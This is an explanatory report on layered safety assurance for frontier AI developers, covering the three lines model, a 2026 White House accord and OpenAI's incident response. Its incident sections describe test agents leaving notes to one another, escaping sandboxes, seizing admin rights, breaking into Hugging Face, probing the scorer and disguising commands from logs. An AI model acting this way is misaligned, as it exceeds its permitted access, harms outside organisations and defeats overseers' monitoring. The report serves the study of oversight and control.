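# Layered assurance for AI safety: internal controls, internal verification, external assessors and the board committee

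## The three lines model and the accord of September 2026

In layered assurance, several groups check the same safety measure, each further removed from the people who run it. The teams that operate the measure check it first. Another team in the company then tests whether it works, an outside organisation tests it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Banks and other large companies have used versions of this approach since the early 2000s. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six American technology companies signed a commitment at the White House to apply layered assurance to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day.

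The arrangement addresses an information problem. The people who build an AI model know it best, so they usually design and run its safety tests and decide whether the results are good enough. Developers publish safety assessments, but each remains the main judge of its own product, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Directors can overrule these people but are poorly placed to do so, because non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them, as Schuett (2022) stresses in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*.

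Suppose a company lets AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) work in a sealed test environment, with a monitor meant to raise an alarm when an agent tries to reach the internet. After a month without an alarm, the engineers who built the monitor tell the board that no agent has tried. They may be right, or the agents may have found a route that the monitor does not cover, in which case neither the engineers nor the directors would know.

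The monitor is a *control*, a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a specified harm. If somebody other than the engineers tests it and gives a reasoned statement that it works, the board has *assurance*. If the tester finds a route the monitor does not cover, the record of that gap is a *finding*. *Escalation* is passing the finding, under a set rule, to someone with more authority, and *remediation* is closing the route and showing that it is closed. All of this is worth only as much as the tester's *independence*, meaning freedom from the interests and powers that could change what the tester examines, concludes or reports. The company may have promised the monitor in its *safety framework*, the published policy in which a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it watches for, the thresholds that matter and the safeguards it will apply.

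### The Institute of Internal Auditors' model

The best-known version of layered assurance comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body with more than 200,000 members. Internal auditors work inside an organisation, examine how it manages risk and answer to its board. The institute did not invent the idea of three lines, and nobody seems to know who did. Schuett mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for banks, suggested something similar in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or an academic paper. Regulators began to recommend the idea after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

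The institute adopted the model in a 2013 position paper under the name "Three Lines of Defense". The lines were then operational management, the risk management and compliance functions, and internal audit (CPA Québec, *Corporate Governance*). In July 2020 the institute revised the model and dropped "of Defense" from the name because decisions about risk are also decisions about opportunities (IIA, 2020). A more practical change was to define the lines as roles, so that a team or even one person can hold both a first-line and a second-line role. All the roles operate at once, so the numbers do not mark stages.

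People in first-line roles supply the product and manage its risks. In the example, they are the engineers who run the agents and the monitor. They are part of management, which reports to the governing body (in a company, the board of directors) on risk and on planned, actual and expected results. The chief executive is normally the main channel for these reports.

Second-line roles belong to specialists who support, monitor and challenge the operating teams: risk managers, compliance officers and information security staff. They are also part of management. A chief risk officer may also report directly to the board, as the law requires in some organisations, notably regulated financial institutions. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. This is because their advice and challenge feed into management's own decisions.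 A risk officer who helped to specify the monitor and agreed to its launch has a stake in whether it is judged good enough.

Internal audit is the third line. It gives assurance and advice on whether risk management is adequate and effective, and it is accountable to the board. The institute bases internal audit's independence on that accountability, on unrestricted access to people, resources and data, and on freedom from interference in planning and carrying out the work. In practice, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet the head of internal audit without managers present. Internal auditors stay out of management's decisions and do not give assurance on anything for which they are, or recently were, responsible. If the head of internal audit is also in charge of legal compliance, for example, a qualified third party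 has to examine compliance.

External assurance providers are not part of the three lines, which divide up roles within one organisation. The institute gives them a supplementary role. They satisfy lawmakers and regulators who want to protect stakeholders, and they provide assurance beyond what insiders supply when management or the board requests it. Since management may make the request, being external does not by itself make an assessor independent of the company.

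Arndorfer and Minto proposed in 2015 that banks should recognise external auditors and supervisory authorities as a fourth line in the model, working closely with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya, whose 2018 study of the model Schuett draws on throughout, replied that more lines would over-complicate it and that neither firms nor regulators wanted the change.

### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

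In December 2022, Jonas Schuett, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described how the three lines model could apply to an AI company. He considered big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, and medium-sized research labs, among which he then counted OpenAI and DeepMind. He concluded from public documents that neither kind of company had adopted the model. The big companies seemed to have internal audit departments, but these tended to neglect AI's risks to society. The labs usually had no internal audit.

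In his scheme, the first line runs from the research lead of a project or the manager of an AI product up to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting final responsibility between executives because that dilutes it. People in the first line identify risks, for example with incident databases or war games, estimate how likely and how severe they are, reduce them, and report to the board. For the second line he proposes the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer as the single point of accountability for the process. Lawyers belong to the second line only while they advise, and move to the first if they decide what the company does to comply.

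Schuett thinks AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams, even though these look like natural candidates to challenge the engineers. This is because people in these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He worries that a team can hold a duty on an organisation chart without acting on it.

The third line is an internal audit team with AI expertise. At a big company this would be a sub-team of the existing audit department, while a lab would have to create the function, or at least give one person the job. The team could test compliance with laws and standards, search for risks that nobody has listed, or examine a model, its training data or the company's governance. It could also bring in a red team, a group that attacks a model to find weaknesses the operating teams and risk managers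 may have missed. It should also review how the company uses the three lines model.

Schuett gives three reasons to expect the three lines model to reduce harms, and considers objections to each. Clear roles should close gaps in coverage, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. One might object that the people matter more than the structure. He agrees that the structure is not enough without able and willing staff, but holds that such staff also need the structure. Internal audit should also expose practices that look good on paper but fail in use, which he considers one of the best arguments for the model. A company might object that some of its staff already do this. He answers that, as far as he knows, it is not their main responsibility and they lack the organisational independence that internal auditors expect.

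His third reason is that directors need what he calls an independent ally inside the company. External auditors could also inform the directors, but they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and an audit usually covers a single point in time. He therefore treats external audit as a complement to internal audit, not a replacement. He acknowledges that, without robust evidence, his case rests on plausibility.

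### The accord and its deadlines

Nearly four years later, the leading American developers accepted much of this structure in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

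The core of the accord is a list of four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full.

1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
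2. An internal team should make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that any issues are remediated. This is the *internal verification team*.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The term *external assessor* covers both kinds of organisation, and some assessments are *embedded*, with the assessor's staff working inside the company for weeks or months.
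4. An independent committee of the board of directors, the *board committee*, should receive reports from the teams operating the controls and from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", and should ensure that the company remedies what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the phrase about hacking. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

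No law currently backs the accord. Trump described it as "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying that the models are complex and very hard for outsiders to examine. That difficulty is real, but it would hamper an external assessor as much as a government inspector.

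*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, criticizes the accord's wording. It was written by someone who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body that can impose security conditions on foreign investments. By law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers, and the word "will" appears only in the promise to hold regular meetings. On this view, a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The criticism is fair about the operative sentence, but it doesn't address a later one, quoted by The Western Journal, in which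 the signatories state that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That is a promise, though it has no date and no measure of completion.

The dates came on 3 December 2026. By then Trump had created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate AI policy. At its first meeting, in October, the task force planned a report on risks and a system for AI labs to warn the government of breaches, but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In December its members met representatives of the signatories. The White House list of companies had SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, as ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* had mentioned in its account of the signing.

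The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The news site Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It does, because outsiders can now see whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline.

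The companies have not yet set a date for the technical controls that monitor alignment. They promised to announce only "a roadmap and timeline" by 31 December, according to the longer quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards arrive, so at first they would have to judge a company against its existing safety framework or a standard of their own choosing. The December statement also gives the auditor the task of monitoring model safety, whereas in September the task was to assess whether the company's controls work. The later wording may simply be loose drafting, but a contract would have to settle which job the auditor has.

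### How the accord differs from the model

The accord's layer numbers do not match the institute's line numbers. Layer three is an outside organisation, while the third line is a function inside the company.

| Role in the IIA's model | Answers to | Counterpart in the accord | Date set on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line: teams that supply the product and manage its risks | Management, which reports to the board | Layer one: internal controls | Roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
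| Second line: support, monitoring and challenge | Management, sometimes also the board | Layer two: internal verification team | 31 December 2026 |
| Third line: internal audit | The board | No layer of its own | None |
| External assurance providers | Outside the lines | Layer three: external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| Governing body | Stakeholders | Layer four: independent board committee | First meeting by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

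None of the accord's four layers creates the internal audit function that the three lines model includes, although the board committee is to hear from "internal" auditors. The drafters may have had in mind the audit departments that large listed companies already run. That reading would suit Google or Meta better than a younger lab, if Schuett's 2022 survey still holds.

They may instead have meant the internal verification team to serve as the internal audit. That would conflict with the institute's rules if the team, which must also ensure that the company fixes the faults, has to direct the repair of the monitor. It could not then give independent assurance on the repaired monitor. Layer two also has none of the protections on which internal audit depends, such as a head whom only the board can dismiss. A company could add these, and the section on internal verification teams covers how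 far companies have done so. As written, layer two is closest to the second line.

Without internal audit, the committee hears from teams that belong to management and from an outside assessor that management may well have chosen. Nearly all the independence in the system then comes from the assessor, which, as Schuett noted, has less context, has less access to sensitive work, and is present only temporarily.

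The accord does not define an independent assessor. It has no rules on assessors' qualifications, test methods or reporting, and gives the government no role in choosing or approving assessors, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out. The companies need not publish the results, so the public may have only a company's word that it passed. The board committee must ensure that the company remedies problems, but the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an assessor reports a serious one. No agency supervises compliance, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Common standards might emerge only from the signatories' regular meetings, in which case the companies under assessment would set the standards themselves.

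Commercial assurance firms noticed the gap quickly. The headline of *Schellman CEO*, a November piece in Fortune by Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" and describes the gap as a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it stands to gain from stricter requirements on who may do the work, but the question is still a good one.

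A narrower gap lies in the phrase "operating as intended", which describes what both the internal verification team and the external assessor must check. Suppose the engineers designed the monitor to watch one type of network connection and it does so without fail. An assessor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended while agents leave by another route. The institute requires internal audit to judge whether risk management is adequate as well as effective. An external assessor could insist on judging adequacy too, but nothing in the accord obliges a company to agree.

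There is a case for keeping the accord short, since detailed technical rules for AI could be out of date within months, whereas a duty to have controls and have them independently tested might last. Congress could later turn the four layers into law and add the missing standards. National Law Review finds the omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement but still calls them the framework's principal weakness. Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as a start. Much therefore depends on what each company writes into its assessor's contract and its board committee's mandate.

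### The objection from banking

Banks formally had all three lines before some of their worst failures. In 2013 the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a joint committee of both Houses, objected that the three lines had blurred responsibility and created a false sense of security. Davies and Zhivitskaya, quoted by Schuett, wrote that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The same could happen with the monitor. An engineer who doubts it might launch anyway because the risk team will look at it. The risk team, short of time, might then approve it because internal audit will test it properly. By the time the auditors arrive, the agents might have been running for months, while the board has been reassured by having three checks.

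Arndorfer and Minto traced the failures in finance to weaknesses in each line. The risk-takers in the first line had incentives to put profit ahead of caution. Risk and compliance staff in the second line were too close to the risk-takers, came to share their appetite for risk, and often lacked the skill to challenge them. The quality of internal audit, the third line, depended on the individual auditors. Zhivitskaya added that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Other critics found that internal auditors intervened too late or sided with the managers they were supposed to watch.

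Defenders of the model, including Schuett, answer that these criticisms describe weak second and third lines, which should be strengthened. Schuett considers the criticisms serious but does not think they discredit the model as a whole. He regards past scandals as only weak evidence against it because the banks may have implemented it badly. Davies and Zhivitskaya, though critical of the model, called it the most carefully articulated risk management system so far.

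The reply is plausible, but if every failure counts as bad implementation, no failure can count against the model. A comparison of organisations that arrange their lines differently would settle the matter, but in 2022 Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model reported that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, rising to 96% among financial institutions. This popularity may owe as much to habit and regulatory encouragement as to results.

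The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample was small and the survey measured perceptions, but other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to the prevention and detection of fraud. The accord has no layer for internal audit, although that function has the most evidence behind it.

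Schuett warns that findings from other industries may not carry over to AI companies, which are built around research and whose products create broader risks. The banking experience still suggests where to look first. If the defenders are right, the three lines work when the people who challenge the operating teams have the standing, skill and information to do so, and the accord does not address any of these conditions. To avoid blurred responsibility, Schuett also proposed making one executive responsible for the risks of the operating teams and one chief risk officer for the risk management process. The accord's four layers include neither post.

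## Internal controls: how a warning becomes a reported incident

Under the accord's first layer, each company runs internal controls, and everyone in the other layers works from what those controls produce. An internal verification team cannot test the monitor in the earlier example until the engineers write down its purpose. At a minimum, the engineers need to state the risk, describe the control, name its owner, choose a measure of whether it works, and set a rule for who hears about failures.

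Knowing that a control is "operating as intended" gives assurance only about the risk stated for it. OpenAI gave an example in its August 2026 technical report on an attack by its own agents. The company had been testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed research environment. The network controls there addressed risks such as uncontrolled outbound traffic and poor visibility of what a model did on the network, but OpenAI does not list cooperation between agents among those risks. One of the controls was an internal service that supplied software packages so that agents would not have to contact public sites. Agents used this service first to leave one another notes and later to get out of the environment.

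The owner of a monitor should be able to stop the run it covers. If security staff own the monitor and a research team owns the run, the person who sees the alarm has to persuade researchers working to a deadline to stop the run.

The number of alarms is a poor measure of how well a monitor works, as the silent monitor in the earlier example showed. A better test is to stage escape attempts and record how many the monitor catches and how soon a person hears about each. OpenAI is now adding automated probes and decoys to its research environment for roughly this purpose. The rule for failures should specify a trigger, a recipient, a time limit and what happens if the recipient does not answer.

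### From signal to escalation

Suppose a developer trains a model by running thousands of copies of it as agents, each on its own task in a sealed environment. One task depends on a file the agent cannot reach, and the agent starts probing for a way onto the internet. OpenAI's agents encountered tasks like this in May 2026.

The *signal* is the trace that the probing leaves, such as an odd network request or a line in the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It is lost if nobody has set up software to read it. OpenAI had long monitored chains of thought, but mainly where its staff used models for coding, and much less in research runs.

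An *alert* notifies staff of some signals. If the threshold is low, staff get so many false alarms that they begin to ignore them, and if it is high, they miss the first attempts. Delay also matters because agents keep working overnight and at weekends. If nobody sees an alert until Monday, an agent can continue all weekend.

In *human review*, someone decides whether the alert is real, how serious it is and whether to stop the run. Stopping is certain to disrupt work immediately, while continuing may do no harm. A reviewer can also mistake an explanation for evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, the strange traffic may no longer concern her once she learns that it comes from a hacking test.

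The review should produce an *incident record* of the time, the model, what staff saw, what they decided and why. If the reviewer closes the alert without one, the next person has to start over, and nobody connects the small events that different teams noticed. The record also needs a category, because that determines which rules apply.

*Escalation* comes next, and it can stall when nobody is sure whose decision it is. The summary can also lose details on the way up, as discussed in the section on written findings.

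OpenAI had already described a chain of this kind before the attack. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as it stood in May 2026, included an incident response plan for AI safety. A warning could come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. The plan had procedures for deciding whether an event counted as an AI safety incident, how severe it was and which teams to notify. Response teams would then contain the problem and look for its cause, and the company would determine whether the law required it to report the incident to the authorities.

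### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release.

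Many ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When agents could not solve them, they looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

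The attack itself took less than three days, but the signs go back much further. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving one another notes in the package service | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service | Around this time an internal team observes the notes and some forbidden internet access; no further step reported |
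| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the service down | Responders discover the administrator-level compromise, rebuild the service and tell its maker, JFrog, about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet again within about a day | None reported |
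| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None reported |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident affects its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders investigate and stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find the link | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym altogether and restricts the research environment's network access |
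| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack publicly | |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a warning and failing to act on one are separate problems, and better monitoring can fix only the first.

The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, is the clearest case of a warning that staff received and partly understood. The responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. OpenAI does not explain the advice. My guess, as suggested above, is that the hacking looked normal because it happened in a hacking test.

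On 5 July, after the service had gone down, responders found proof that agents had taken control of it. They closed the flaw that the agents had used, and OpenAI reported it to JFrog the next day. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but its existence "and the significance of the inter-agent communication" were, in OpenAI's words, "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company therefore treated the event as a software vulnerability, for which it had an established procedure. It restarted the tests with that flaw repaired, and the agents found another one.

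All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. OpenAI does not say whether that affected the response.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack almost by accident. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its own clean-up, which *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. By then a week had passed since the break-in ended.

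Containment took hours after the right alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account, and responders did much of the removal work in the first hours of 20 July. Once OpenAI had identified the scope of the activity, the response teams reported regularly to executives. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July and updated it as the investigation went on. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

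Much of this relies on the company's own account. Wijk and colleagues examined what the agents did, but their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and its planned fixes. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so they could not judge the decision of 27 June. Several researchers told them that the models had shown a general tendency to set up improvised message boards since at least May, a tendency OpenAI's report does not mention. This suggests that the notes in the package service were not an isolated case, though Wijk and colleagues do not record when the researchers first noticed it.

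Agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, and all the cases found were small tests of the technique. These tests still matter because an incident record is only as reliable as the logs behind it, and the agents under investigation had been experimenting with those logs.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledges that, at least in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, with the goal of covering all use of models with access to tools. Staff should receive a notification within 30 minutes after the monitors detect worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Those paged have the authority to end the experiment.

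OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The 27 June run continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop, but under the new rule someone would have had to show that it was safe to continue.

When OpenAI published the report, it was still developing other measures, including a list of behaviours that trigger escalation at each level of severity, such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also promised to settle who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI had to clarify these rights in August, which suggests that they were unclear in July, even though its incident plan was already in force. It notes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its older categories of safety incident and security incident.

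The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and changed nothing. An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had made a different decision, so the 30-minute rule seems to me the most valuable change. It is also the easiest to weaken, since every false alarm that halts an expensive run will create pressure to relax it.

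### Warnings that fit no category

Some events pass through the whole internal reporting chain but go no further because no rule requires outside disclosure. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

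Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that does not fully address the allegation about executives.

OpenAI's explanation has some basis in the rules. The company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. A wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But an incident on an abandoned website differs from one on a major platform mainly in what the agents happened to reach. If a company reports only the events that do damage, outsiders won't learn of near misses that might have warned them.

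On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* groups Anthropic with Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported such incidents months after the fact. A gap of that length can arise because nobody noticed the breach or because people noticed and waited. The remedy is better monitoring in the first case and a disclosure deadline in the second, so a useful incident report should give the date of discovery as well as the date of the event. OpenAI's chronology of the Hugging Face attack gives both dates, and without it nobody outside could tell that staff had seen the agents' message board in June.

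### California's complaint

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, alleging violations of state law. The state has yet to prove the allegations in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which it makes "based on information and belief".

The state says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without OpenAI's definition of a loss of control. It would be alarming if agents had broken into other organisations 80 times, but less so if they had briefly reached forbidden websites, which is closer to what monitoring should find. The state also lists attacks on targets other than Hugging Face, including code databases, informational websites and foreign government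 databases that hold sensitive health information.

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If the state can prove this, it would matter more for the accord than the count, because an external assessor could find those policies adequate even if the company did not follow them. The state adds that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of.

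OpenAI's August report differs from the state's account on two points. The state says that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the report, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and its staff approached Hugging Face with the credentials. The accounts differ less than they appear to, because OpenAI's tools detected the intrusion into its own systems, but staff needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the agents to the attack.

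The larger dispute is over whether the attack was foreseeable. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents, and describes it as the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. That would have been a respectable defence in April 2026, but it is much weaker for the period after 27 June, because by then staff had watched agents in the same kind of test coordinate and reach beyond their environment.

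### OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents

On 16 September 2026, after the row over the German wiki, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or added them to the document that accompanies a new model.

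Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, they assign each case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases go on a slow track with no fixed timetable.

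With the right to flag, someone on the internal team that saw the agents' notes in May would now have somewhere to report what they saw, even if it looked like neither a security breach nor a safety incident. The company also promises to lean towards publication when it is unsure how much an incident matters, according to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards*.

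The first six reports show how long such cases had previously taken to surface. In one, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then cited it as a source, which the public learned eleven months later. Another describes models that used an internal software repository as a message board while searching for missing files, much like the events of May. OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual instances and do not indicate how often models misbehave. Readers cannot work out the rate from them, because the company selects the reports and does not publish the total number of runs or flags. They also cannot reconcile the six reports with the 80 losses of control in California's complaint.

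OpenAI's leaders decide which flags deserve investigation, and its staff decide what to publish. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. For now, an employee whose flag isn't acted on has no further recourse under the framework. An internal verification team could help by logging every flag and comparing the log with what the company investigated and published, but it would need access to the cases that the safety staff turned down.

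The slow track is the weakest point. OpenAI told readers of the framework that the Hugging Face attack would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). In July the company disclosed the attack one day after it had established the link. Under the framework, an identical attack would have no deadline, while an uploaded file would have one of six or twelve days. Holding back technical details makes sense when a flaw remains open or another company is still cleaning up, but those reasons do not apply to a short statement that an incident has occurred. OpenAI could set a deadline for that statement and leave the full account to the slow track.

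## Internal verification teams and internal audit

At OpenAI on 27 June 2026, the monitoring tool worked and the failure came afterwards, so a team that tested only the tool would have passed it. Someone inside the company also has to examine how people respond to alerts and whether the rules they follow are good enough.

The accord assigns all checking inside a company to one internal verification team. Companies with the full three lines divide this work between two teams. A verification or risk team tests controls and advises the people who run them. Internal audit judges the whole system, including the verification team's work, and reports to the board.

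Some of the confusion between these jobs arises because "internal audit" has two senses, which Schuett (2023) distinguishes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Loosely, it is any audit by a company's own staff. In corporate governance, it is a specific function that evaluates how well the company manages risk, is independent of senior management and exists to inform the board. A company could call its verification team "internal audit" in the loose sense and leave its directors believing they have the function in the strict sense.

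### Two checks on one monitor

A verification team would test the monitor in the earlier example, which watches for agents trying to reach the internet, by staging escape attempts. It would tell the engineers which routes the monitor misses and test again after they fix it. The team would report to a manager, such as a chief risk officer.

Internal auditors would ask who chose the escape routes for those tests, and whether the list includes routes that agents have used before. They would pick a sample of old alerts and find out what each recipient did and who approved it. They might also restage a few escapes to check the verification team's results. Their report would go to the board committee, and managers could respond to it but not change it.

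| | Internal verification team | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the monitor catch escape attempts, and does someone hear in time? | Can the board rely on the monitor, the rules around it and the verification team's results? |
| Evidence | Staged escapes, detection rates, delays | Past alerts and decisions, test plans, interviews, a few repeated tests |
| Part in repairs | Advises the engineers and retests | Checks that the repair happened |
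| Reports to | Management | The board committee |
| Likely to miss | A risk that nobody asked it to test | A technical flaw beyond the auditors' skill |

Schuett draws the same distinction between the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit and tells the board how far to trust that account. For example, the chief audit executive might warn that the method for evaluating risks is flawed.

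The December agreement leaves the verification team's job unclear, as well as the external auditor's. In the White House wording quoted by CNA, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If "to monitor model safety" applies to the team too, the team will be running a control, which is the job of the accord's first layer, and it cannot independently verify its own monitoring. A company can avoid this problem by having one group monitor the models and another test how well the first group does it.

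### Schuett's argument for internal audit

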